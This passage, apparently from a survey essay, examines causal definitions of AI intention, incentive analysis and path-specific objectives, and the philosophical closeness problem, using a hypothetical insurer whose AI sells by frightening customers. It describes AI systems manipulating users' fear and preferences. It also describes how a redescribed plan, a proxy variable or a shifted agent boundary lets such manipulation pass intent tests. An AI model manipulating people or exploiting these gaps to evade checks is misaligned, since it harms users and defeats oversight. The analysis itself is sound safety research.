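The results so far depend on comparing each plan with the plain offer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to the analyst, and two more of their examples show why. Daniel can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1 in overhead. He picks the first, which is worth 8 to him after overhead. It seems natural to say he intends to support both schools and clinics.

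Their definition gives a different answer if the alternatives are the other programme and doing nothing. With 5 schools guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 9, so guaranteeing the schools is enough, and Daniel doesn't count as intending the clinics. If doing nothing is the only alternative, the analyst has to guarantee both the schools and the clinics, so Daniel intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that the default action will often be the natural comparison.

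A larger set of alternatives sometimes works better. In another of their examples, someone can either save George or save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, and chooses to save George. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, the rescuer intends only to save George. Adding the option of saving Tom and Jim shows that the rescuer also intends to protect the shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which alternatives to consider.

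An insurer could exploit this disagreement by sending the discounted bulletin and persuading the analyst to count the scare letters, as well as the plain offer, among the alternatives. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's wording, a set of effects is minimal only if no smaller set would make any of the alternatives as good as the chosen plan. But the letters would produce 20 sales, more than the bulletin's 18.1, even if the analyst guaranteed none of the bulletin's effects. The smallest sufficient set is therefore empty, and the system intends nothing, not even the fear. If the analyst requires a nonempty set, the fear is still excluded, because guaranteeing the bulletin's 10.1 calm sales would raise the letters' total to 26.1, which makes the calm sales sufficient on their own.

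Ward and colleagues have a similar clause about minimal sets, but their proofs hold one alternative fixed while looking for smaller sets. Read this way, their definition still counts the fear as intended. The analyst can pick the plain offer, which needs both effects guaranteed, and the letters don't affect that comparison. Adding an alternative can then lengthen the list of intended effects but can't shorten it. To clear the bulletin, the insurer would have to get the plain offer removed from the set of alternatives.

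The recommender example also depends on this reading. The helpful policy earns exactly as much as the addictive one, so if the analyst compared the addictive policy with the best of all alternatives, the alternative would do as well without any guaranteed outcome, and the system would count as intending nothing.

Someone who prefers Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's wording could instead exclude from the alternatives any plan the system was not allowed to choose. Their definition assumes an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility. If the letters remain among the alternatives, a system that passes over them because of a ban doesn't fit that assumption. Under rule 1, the other permitted plans are the plain offer and the discounted bulletin. Compared with these, the alarming bulletin's fear counts as intended on either reading. The first view can therefore still handle the insurer's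 manoeuvre, but only if someone other than the insurer decides which alternatives to compare.

### When fear sales no longer count

Now suppose the system's utility counts only calm sales, as under rule 3. The discounted bulletin is worth 10.1 and the plain offer 10. Guaranteeing the bulletin's fear leaves the plain offer's value at 10, while guaranteeing the bulletin's calm sales raises it to 10.1. The system therefore intends the calm sales and not the fear, whichever reading of the definition the analyst uses. The path theorem gives the same answer, because no path now leads from fear to utility.

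But the system still sends the discounted bulletin, and 8 of every 100 customers still buy out of fear. The definition correctly identifies a change in the system's reasons, but a customer reading the bulletin would notice no difference. The first view solves the problem for someone who objects to software that exploits fear, but in this case it does nothing for someone who wants customers to be less afraid.

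An inspector could also ask about the intentions of the people who built the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) extends Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design. An outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. If the insurer adopted rule 3 because it knew the fear sales would continue, the fear would be intentional in this sense even though the system gains nothing from it.

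The same approach might help with the sales department that keeps whichever copies of the system sell most. No copy intends the fear, but the inspector can treat the department's selection as the choice to be explained. Fear is then one of the reasons for that choice, because the department would have been just as happy to keep a copy that wrote calmly if it had brought in the same fear-driven sales.

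### Reading intentions from behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition for cases where the system's utility is unknown. An observer makes a set of outcomes happen regardless of what the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, and the set is minimal, the agent counts as intending those outcomes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent maximises expected utility after every such change to its environment and prefers its own policy to an alternative only when its own is strictly better.

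Their first demonstration reinterprets earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was in front of it, so it counts as intending to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes containing the coin, which isn't feasible.

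They then tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced. They reported a handful of illustrative conversations and did not measure a success rate. In one, a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

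In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user mentioned a banana but continued if the user mentioned an apple. They also told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then steered the conversation towards monkeys, and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". It therefore counts as intending the user to say "monkey" as well as "banana".

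In one demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a military explosive, and it did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the behaviour, a naive application of the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text as instructions for C-4 until the user named it, so it never intended to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood all along, and the mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. An insurer that told its system that customers were already frightened would face the same difficulty,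 because the system might change its tone out of sympathy.

### Limits of the definition

Ward and colleagues state that their definition captures only direct intent, the legal term for aiming at a result. It leaves out results that an agent foresees as almost certain but does not aim at. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a plane owner who blows up the plane in flight for the insurance money. Under that definition, the owner intends the explosion and the payout but not the passengers' deaths. Ashton treats this as a reason to add a separate definition for near-certain side effects.

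The definition also depends on the agent's own causal model. Ward and colleagues use a standard example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know who the pedestrian is, so under the definition he doesn't intend this death. That seems right for Louis, but the same reasoning could excuse the insurer's system. If its model attributes sales caused by fear to searches of the flood map, and has no path from fear to those searches, the system can't intend the fear, however much it profits from that fear.

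Ashton suggests that an algorithm might exploit this by misjudging how likely a result is, or by narrowing its future options to one so that it never has to choose. Some systems have no causal model at all. Ashton (2020) observes in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* that many successful game-playing agents simply react to their inputs. Courts would then have to judge such systems by an outside standard or accept that some of them never intend to break any law.

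*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) explores a partial answer, using a legal account on which people intend a result if they want it, believe an action might bring it about and act because of that belief. The account doesn't mention planning. An agent trained by reward could arguably want what the reward favours, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. The paper concedes that calling this tendency a belief may stretch the word too far.

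Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, restate Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition for an objective model of the situation that all the agents share, rather than the agent's own model. They suggest this may suit an arbiter or a system designer. The insurer's system would then no longer escape the definition through its mistake about map searches. But using a shared model could also mean crediting an agent with reasons it never had, as with Louis and the pedestrian.

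Even an accurate model requires a choice of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, whereas if a single variable covers both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way, and suggest using a single variable when the person diverting the trolley can't imagine the man being hit and surviving.

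Other researchers build the distinction into a logic instead of a causal model. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that someone can intend one thing without intending another that they know to be equivalent. Its logic aims to keep foreseen side effects from counting as intended. A rule-writer worried about laundering needs the opposite, because the insurer would like to claim that it intends customers to take the risk seriously but doesn't intend them to be afraid. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a well-known textbook calls the attempt to define intention "the road to hell", and still describes consensus on a formal definition as an open problem.

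Finally, Ashton objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires someone to supply a utility for every combination of events, including nonsensical ones such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. The insurer's table has the same weakness. It includes the sales the insurer would make with a plain offer if customers were as frightened as the scare letters would make them. No sales record contains that figure, because a plain offer doesn't frighten anyone.

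## Second view: remove what the AI gains from the response

An inspector who applies the first view's definition has to examine each plan, choose alternatives to compare it with, and estimate sales that no record contains. People who hold the second view would rather change the score the system maximises. If frightening a customer never adds to that score, a search for high-scoring plans will not favour plans for being frightening, however many it considers. The insurer's rule 3 is a simple version of this idea.

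The approach is meant for responses that nobody knows how to reward. Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons this might happen. The outcomes may have no proper ranking, as with political views, or the designer may not trust anyone to write the ranking down. The law may forbid the objective, as it might for trading software that deliberately moves a market price. Or the system may be able to tamper with the part of the world that computes its reward. Leaving the response out of the reward does not help, because the response can still affect something the reward includes. The news app's score has no term for alarm, but alarm still raises the score by increasing the number of opens.

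### What counts as a gain

*Agent Incentives* divides the instrumental control incentive into two questions: whether a variable is useful to control, and whether the agent can control it. The test introduced with the news app combines them: it resets a variable X to the value it would have had under another decision, d, and checks whether expected utility changes. The full definition also allows for what the agent has observed, written pa, and requires, for every optimal policy π*, that

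E_π*[U(X_d) | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

With no restriction, the optimal plan for the insurer's system is to send the scare letters, so the right side is 20. With fear at the level a plain offer would produce, the left side is 4.

The condition has to hold for every optimal policy, so a single exception is enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive. In the earlier example of a recommender whose user will watch either the preferred show or something addictive, the helpful policy is optimal and gains nothing from craving, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on craving. But the addictive policy is also optimal, and training might produce it.

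As with intention, the incentive requires a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Carey uses a simple case to prove that any diagram with such a path allows the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, and each variable on the path copies the one before it. The best decision is 1, which yields a utility of 1, and resetting X to the value it would have had if the decision were 0 lowers the utility to 0.

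When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on the others, which complicates the definition. Carey's example is a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial if it has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because then no setting of the second dial will open the lock. A designer can still use the diagram to rule out an incentive by treating all the other decisions as chance events and looking for a path through X. If there is no such path, no choice of policy at the other decisions can create the incentive.

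A designer can break the path in two places. Carey and colleagues discuss a recommender that gains clicks by changing its users' opinions. They see little that a designer can do about the link from posts to opinions, since posts will influence people, but the designer does control the link from opinions to the score. They propose scoring the recommender on clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't raise its score.

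### Scoring an action as if the response had followed its default course

The path-specific objective extends this redesign to any part of the world a designer wants to protect. Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the world into the delicate part, Z, and the rest. They then choose a default action, ā, and score each candidate action, a, by

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Z_ā is the course the delicate part, Z, would have taken under the default action. Everything else responds to the action a as usual. The system computes Z_ā, simulates the rest of the world for each candidate action with Z held to that course, and picks the action with the highest result. If the system will act again later, the calculation also assumes some policy for those later actions.

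This new score closely resembles the left side of the incentive test, where X takes the value it would have had under another decision. The test detects an incentive when replacing the response changes the utility. A path-specific objective already replaces the response, so replacing it again changes nothing. Two plans that differ only in how much they frighten people get the same score, and a plan that gives up anything useful in order to frighten them scores lower. For this to work, the calculation must also block indirect routes. If the insurer's discount got neighbours talking about floods and their talk spread fear, the sales from that fear must not count.

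The designer still has to decide what the default course is. Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled approach is to choose a policy that people trust and work out how Z would develop under it. For a recommender, that could mean predicting what users' opinions would be if it had shown them posts picked by the trusted policy. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule of thumb for how opinions change on their own, or assume they stay as they are. With any of these methods, the estimate must not depend on anything the action affects. If an insurer estimated the "usual level" of fear from customers who had just read the system's letters, it would give the system a reason to frighten them again.

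The score also requires facts that experiments can't generally supply. To score the scare letters, the insurer has to know how customers would respond if they read the letters but were only as frightened as a plain offer would make them. Farquhar and colleagues explain that once decisions have effects over more than one step, no experiment can determine such quantities without further assumptions. A simulation can determine them, because the programmer can rerun it with the same chance events and a different value of Z. Carey points to 2022 work by Micah Carroll and others that gives assumptions under which a designer could infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over many interactions.

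### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a very small simulated world. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always works but is slow, so it earns only 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can clear the way by barging the person into the river, which earns no points in itself.

The delicate part of the state is the person's position. The path-specific agent scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so it treats the short path as blocked. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues calculated a corrected score, which deducts 11 points for barging.

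| Agent | What it does | Points earned | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a one-in-ten chance of a random action | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty for barging would have fixed this task, but they designed their method for cases in which nobody can write such a penalty. The method loses 9 points here, which they regard as the correct result because the points never measured everything the designer cared about.

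The third agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then uses the short path, since the person's position at that moment is a fact about the world. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. An insurer might be less comfortable with it, because a system that had frightened the insurer's customers last month, for whatever reason, could take their fear as given this month and use it to sell to them.

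The method can still let the agent harm the person as a side effect. Suppose the task also had a narrow ledge worth 2 points, and using it always knocked the person into the river. The path-specific agent would take the ledge, because it would score 2 points wherever the person ended up, more than the 1 point it would get otherwise.

### A recommender whose users drift

The other experiment used a simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built to study hidden incentives. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the system picks a type of article for each user in a sample and gets a point for every click. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. Whether or not they click, users become more interested in whatever the system shows them.

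Each recommender learns by adjusting its predictions to the clicks it gets. Every 10 steps, an outer process copies the best recommenders over the worst ones. This rewards changing users' tastes, because a recommender whose users have become more predictable gets more clicks and is more likely to be kept. The outer process plays the same role as the insurer's sales department, which kept whichever copies of its system sold the most.

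Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to influence their loyalty, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score that the outer process used to compare recommenders, calculating it as if preferences had followed a default course. They tried three defaults: preferences stay frozen at their starting values, develop as they would under random recommendations, or shift so that each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step.

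Across 100 repetitions of the simulation, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation default slowed it slightly more. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders between separate groups of users, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it. It slowed early learning but later made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders repeatedly show people the same topics.

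Preferences kept drifting under every method. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. The path-specific score removed only the drift that came from rewarding recommenders for changing people. The rest came from showing people articles at all, and good recommendations sped it up.

The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, since the modified score reduced the influence that selection had produced. It is weak evidence of how large the remaining drift would be among real users, because the simulation assumes that people always come to like what they see. Farquhar and colleagues offered a corrected score for the barging task but could not offer one here. They write that they do not really know what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

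### The condition of stability

Because some influence always remains, Farquhar and colleagues claim safety only for stable things, which unintended influence is unlikely to harm. They explain the difference between stable and manipulable things with an example. A program may require users to type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a store of code. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password would guard against both. Path-specific objectives suit things with the first kind of protection, which works against carelessness but not against a deliberate attack.

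Showing that something is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one natural pattern of behaviour with bad results. If someone can damage a thing deliberately, the same action taken for another purpose could damage it too. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and only evidence about the particular case can establish it. Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume stability for parts of a computer system that engineers can isolate, and for things that already withstand competing pressures. They suggest political preferences as an example, since campaigners push people in many directions and most people can still think for themselves.

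This argument works best if an indifferent system pushes people in no particular direction. A recommender with a path-specific objective still has a goal, which it pursues in the same way with every user. If the content that interests a user most would also radicalise them, the system consistently pushes them toward radicalisation, as effectively as if that were its goal. Farquhar and colleagues call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave their study to future work. Carey likewise says it is still an open question which proposed applications involve variables robust enough for the method.

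The designer also has to make an ethical choice about which parts of the world are delicate, and observe those parts well enough to predict their default course. Farquhar and colleagues note that this is hard for states of mind such as beliefs.

### The longsword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman criticize the earlier redesign based on users' original opinions, but their criticism also applies to path-specific objectives. They argue that a system can keep acting as if it were manipulating people even though its score excludes the manipulated variable.

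Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. An AI chooses each new player's first opponent, and its goal is to increase spending. If it picks a strong opponent with an expensive weapon, the player loses, credits the weapon and buys one. To stop the AI from gaining by inflating the player's opinion of a weapon, the designers have it predict purchases as if that opinion had not changed.

In one version, the AI can choose an opponent with a plain longsword or a flashy, costly sword. The two swords are equally good, and the player knows it. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, so only esteem differs between the matches. With esteem held at its original level, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases. It therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, but as Armstrong and Gorman point out, it also loses nothing,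 so the redesign still permits the manipulative choice.

In the other version, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is also no better than the longsword, but players use it differently. Someone who loses to a mace starts to learn how to fight with one, so knowledge and esteem now change together.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's esteem | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
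| Longsword | Swords | Unchanged | Longsword |
| Mace | Maces | Higher for the mace | Mace |
| Mace, with esteem held at its original level | Maces | Unchanged | Never observed |

To score the mace opponent, the AI has to fill in the last row. In one model that fits the data, esteem causes mace purchases, and the model predicts that this player will buy a longsword. In another that fits equally well, knowledge causes them, and the model predicts that the player will buy a mace. An AI that has learned the second model will keep choosing the opponent with the mace, as it did before the redesign.

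With enough data, the AI might find a few players who learned about maces without coming to admire them. But these players may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then use what the artist did to decide how to treat every player.

Carey and colleagues had briefly warned in their original proposal that the absence of an incentive is meaningful in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for the protected one. Armstrong and Gorman's example shows how easily a proxy can arise, because most experiences that change how much a person wants something also change what the person knows about it.

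One design that Armstrong and Gorman mention avoids the problem by basing the hypothetical on a random future event that the AI's present decisions can't affect. Such an event has no proxies among the things the AI is doing now. This helps little with human responses, which by definition result from what the AI did.

### The replies

The researchers who had proposed the redesign welcomed the criticism and renamed the incentive, as described earlier. They agreed that side-effect influence was especially concerning when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because when a proxy is available, the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected variable. The researchers accepted that there might be subtleties here and did not continue the exchange.

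The two sides were describing different failures. The reply about side effects applies to a coincident byproduct, such as the fear that comes with the insurer's discounted bulletin under rule 3. In the mace example, if esteem drives the purchases but the AI's model attributes them to knowledge, the AI still selects the opponent partly for the money that esteem brings in. The player's inflated esteem is then a sought byproduct, and the redesign has failed at its own task. If knowledge drives the purchases, the same choice of opponent is a permitted sale and the esteem is coincidental. The designers can't tell which case they have from records of matches and purchases.

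Koen Holtman, a researcher who designs agents that plan in deliberately altered models of the world, defended the redesign while accepting many of its limits. In one of his examples, a recommender picks a series of five posts, and the user may leave instead of clicking on the next one. The user clicks on a post about cats half the time and on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but a user who clicks on that first panda post becomes fond of pandas and clicks on every panda post after it.

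If the user has to click to reach each post, five panda posts bring an average of 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts bring about 0.97. A recommender that maximises clicks will therefore show pandas. If it instead calculates with the user's original opinions held fixed, it gives every panda post a 40% chance of a click, for a total of about 0.66, so it shows cats. This redesign stops the system from giving up clicks now to create a taste that brings more clicks later. Holtman preferred to say that such a design suppresses the incentive rather than removes it. If every available post changes people's opinions, the system will change them whichever post it chooses.

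Holtman also doubted that designers could easily obtain a model of each user's original opinions. A real service would have to build it from the pooled clicks of many people, most of whom the service had already influenced. Carey and colleagues had suggested training the prediction model on users who had each seen only one post, or assuming that seeing one post does not affect how people respond to another. Holtman thought the one-post method would work but would leave so little data that recommendations might become much worse. He rejected the second assumption as false in practice.

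For the mace, he proposed protecting knowledge as well as esteem. The AI would then predict purchases as if the player had learned nothing from the match, and the proxy would stop working. Other proxies might remain, and the designers could protect those too, but each addition would leave the AI less able to increase sales, even by means nobody objects to. Holtman observed that a designer who wanted to go that far could more simply choose opponents at random. The insurer would face the same choice if it protected fear, then map searches, then everything else that rises when people are afraid.

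### Where the agent begins and ends

A diagram can also show no incentive because of where its author drew the agent's boundary. Carey gives an example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, of a system that uses Q-learning. Such a system learns to predict how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the whole system counts as the agent and real reward as its utility, a path runs from the action through the future state of the world to the reward, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive on that state.

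Now suppose the agent is only the part that picks the highest prediction. Its utility is that prediction, which depends on the present state and the action. The future state no longer lies on a path to utility, so the agent has no incentive to influence it, and any influence it does have is a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same software with the same behavior. Carey notes that the software's influence may still be finely tuned to the reward, and that researchers do not yet have a way to draw the boundary that avoids this dependence.

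*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes a related case. Some learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor's objective is a good score from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict the real reward. Considered alone, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. But it behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward.

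The insurer could make this mistake without noticing. Suppose it rewarded its system according to sales forecasts from a separate model trained on ordinary sales records. Customers' fear would not enter the system's score directly, but the model would still forecast higher sales for frightening messages because such messages had sold well. To remove the gain from fear, the insurer would also have to exclude sales made through fear from the forecasts.

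### The impact incentive

Carey's impact incentive covers side effects as well as means. The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy, π′, such as always sending the plain offer. It also needs a measure of distance, δ, and a threshold, c. The agent has an impact incentive on a variable W if, for every optimal policy π, there is some way chance might turn out in which

δ(W_π, W_π′) > c

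W_π is the variable's value under the optimal policy, and W_π′ is its value under the baseline. The utility affects the inequality only by determining which policies are optimal.

Under rule 3, the insurer's best plan is the discounted bulletin, which frightens people more than the plain offer. The system therefore has an impact incentive on fear, provided the threshold is low enough, but no instrumental control incentive on it. If the discount works slightly less well, the plain offer becomes the best plan, and the impact incentive disappears because the best plan and the baseline are the same. Carey's example is a recommender that changes people's preferences because the persuasive videos are ones they would have clicked on anyway.

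The graphical test for an impact incentive requires only that the variable and the utility both lie downstream of the decision. It therefore covers every variable that meets the path test for an instrumental control incentive, as well as those on side branches, such as fear under rule 3. It also works better for the Q-learning example. The future state of the world remains downstream of the agent's action however narrowly the diagram defines the agent, so an impact incentive remains possible.

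The wider criterion can rule out much less. If the agent's decision affects its utility at all, every other variable the decision affects meets the criterion, including the alarm caused by accurate river bulletins and a pupil's grasp of mathematics. The diagram does not show whether these effects are large or harmful. A designer who has adopted a path-specific objective could use the criterion to list the responses the system might still produce, but would then have to measure them.

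## Third view: a means can always be redescribed as a side effect

Someone has to define a response before anyone can test whether a system intends it or stop the system from gaining by it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's verdict on the trolley changed when the collision and the death became a single variable. Rule 3 allowed the scare letters again when the insurer's model credited fear sales to map searches. People who hold the third view expect failures like these to recur. They argue that however carefully a rule describes the forbidden means, someone can describe the same plan in finer detail, so that the forbidden thing counts as a side effect instead of a means.

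### Directing the intention

The complaint goes back at least to 1656, when Blaise Pascal began publishing his *Provincial Letters* against the Jesuits. In the seventh letter, a Jesuit priest explains the method of "directing the intention". If priests cannot stop people from doing something forbidden, he says, they can at least teach them to do it for a permitted purpose. By this method, a man whose enemy slaps him may not strike back for revenge, but he may draw his sword to save his honour. A man challenged to a duel may stroll to the field where his challenger is waiting and defend himself if the challenger attacks.

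Pascal's joke is that nothing changes except what the swordsman tells himself. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1961), in *War and Murder*, made the same charge against Catholic thinkers of her own time. She traced the abuse to the idea that intention is an inner act you can produce at will, so that you can make an action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to do. On this view, a servant may hold the ladder for his criminal master if he means only to keep his job, and a pilot may destroy a city if he thinks of the innocent deaths as accidental.

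Anscombe, a Catholic, was defending the doctrine of double effect. Someone who goes to prison rather than do wrong may know they will lose their job, but no reasonable person would say they intend to lose it. She argued that if people were as responsible for what they foresee as for what they do, refusing to do something wicked could make them murderers of anyone who died as a result, and no absolute prohibition would survive. Her remedy was to look at the means a person chooses, because people intend those means whatever they tell themselves.

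So neither the insurer nor the system can justify the scare letters by writing "to inform customers" in a plan or a log, which is the crudest kind of laundering. Choosing a legitimate target doesn't help either. Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, describes a bomber who lacks the fuel to fly over a group of children but can reach a munitions building. He bombs it because the explosion will kill the children and their deaths will terrify the population into surrendering, which makes him a terror bomber even though destroying munitions is normally tactical bombing.

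Anscombe conceded that in some borderline cases it is hard to tell the means from things that are incidental to them but inseparable in the circumstances. She did not think that bombing a whole city was one of these cases. Later critics have argued that almost every case is borderline.

### The closeness problem

In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the entrance. Floodwater is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote the excuse Foot invents for the explorers, that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that believers in double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say how to separate a means from a side effect.

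Alexander Pruss gives a case with the same fault in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. A magnate hires someone to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal they see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The killer pleads that they intended to kill a mammal, and that the plan did not depend on its being human. Jeff McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) considers a person who can stop an attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. On a view close to Aquinas's, the defender can intend only to incapacitate the attacker while foreseeing that the flames will kill him.

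Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, explains that such cases all arise because intentions are so fine-grained that a person almost never has to intend harm. The doctrine therefore needs a criterion for when an effect is too close to the intended one to count as incidental, and such a criterion has been hard to find.

Jonathan Bennett applied the point to the doctrine's standard example in lectures in 1980. He observed that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they then came back to life, his plan would have worked just as well. The usual test for telling him from the tactical bomber is whether his plan would fail if the civilians escaped unhurt. It would not fail if they still appeared to be dead, so the test no longer distinguishes the two.

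Neil Delaney answers in *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* that something has to produce the convincing scene. The bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill people, so killing is still one of his means. A causal diagram makes the disagreement easier to see. Delaney's version has a single path:

bombs → deaths → appearance of death → surrender

Bennett's redescription gives the deaths a branch of their own:

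bombs → deaths

bombs → appearance of death → surrender

In the second diagram no path runs from the deaths to the surrender, so by Ward and colleagues' theorem the bomber can't intend them.

Bennett's move works less well on human responses than on deaths. Kamm points out that terror bombing raises a separate question about the survivors, whom the bomber terrorizes in order to end the war. Survivors who only seemed afraid might not press for surrender. Similarly, customers who only seemed afraid would have no reason to buy flood cover. The insurer therefore has to claim that it needs some other mental state, such as a sense of urgency about flooding, and that the customers' fear is a regrettable side effect.

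That claim also has two possible diagrams. Either the message causes fear and the fear causes urgency, or the message causes each separately. Which is true depends on the customers, and an experiment might settle it, perhaps by finding a wording that creates urgency without fear. Sales records alone may fit both diagrams, as Armstrong and Gorman's mace example did. In cases like this, the closeness problem is largely a problem of measurement. The problem is harder when the two things are not separate events, as with the man's death and his being blown to pieces. If neither can change without the other, there is no reason to give them separate variables in a causal diagram.

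### When two effects are too close to separate

Foot considered saying that anything very close to what people literally aim at counts as part of their aim. She asked what the criterion of closeness would be but did not supply one. In her 1967 paper, she concluded that the distinction between direct and oblique intention was irrelevant to the moral question, though she later wrote that she had been wrong about this.

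FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, tries to supply the missing criterion. He argues that a harm is too close to separate from what the agent chose when the chosen thing constitutes the harm rather than merely causing it. In the circumstances, being blown to pieces is what the man's death consists of, so the explorers can't choose one without the other. When a tactical bomber destroys a factory, however, the destruction only causes the deaths next door, so those deaths are side effects.

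The criterion works for the cave case but has trouble with slower harms. Suppose someone pushes a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the track. The collision stops the trolley, and the bystander dies of the injuries a minute later. If the collision merely causes the death, the pusher can claim to have intended only the collision.

The insurer could use the same gap. Fear arguably includes an urge to act on the danger, so urgency may be part of fear. In that case the insurer's excuse fails under FitzPatrick's criterion. But the sleepless night that follows and the spending a customer can't afford are only effects of the fear. The insurer can still call them side effects, even if they are what the rule-writer cares about most.

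*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) draws the line differently. It states the doctrine's conditions in formal logic so that a theorem prover can check a plan against them. To decide whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the first effect. If the second effect no longer follows, the first was a means. For example, suppose a stone hits a window and breaks it. If the program deletes every statement about the stone, it no longer follows that the window breaks, so the stone's flight was a means to breaking it.

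Separating fear from urgency doesn't get around this test, since both involve the same customer. But the test can be too strict. Deleting a customer also deletes that customer's purchase, so any fear felt before a purchase counts as a means to it, even in someone who would have bought calmly. The test can also be too lenient. If the programmer has written that the cave's exit is open unless somebody blocks it, deleting the fat man opens the exit and the explorers escape, so his death counts as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition a first attempt that is far from perfect.

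In 2015 Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless rejected a series of proposed criteria and concluded that the problem was probably intractable. They suggested that the difficulty comes from a common defense of the doctrine, which is that it is wrong to aim at evil. If "evil" already means something wrong, that defense is circular. If it means only something bad for somebody, aiming at it is often innocent, as when a coach makes a team run until it hurts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports no clear resolution, and Lee's *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection, a dilemma, remains unsolved.

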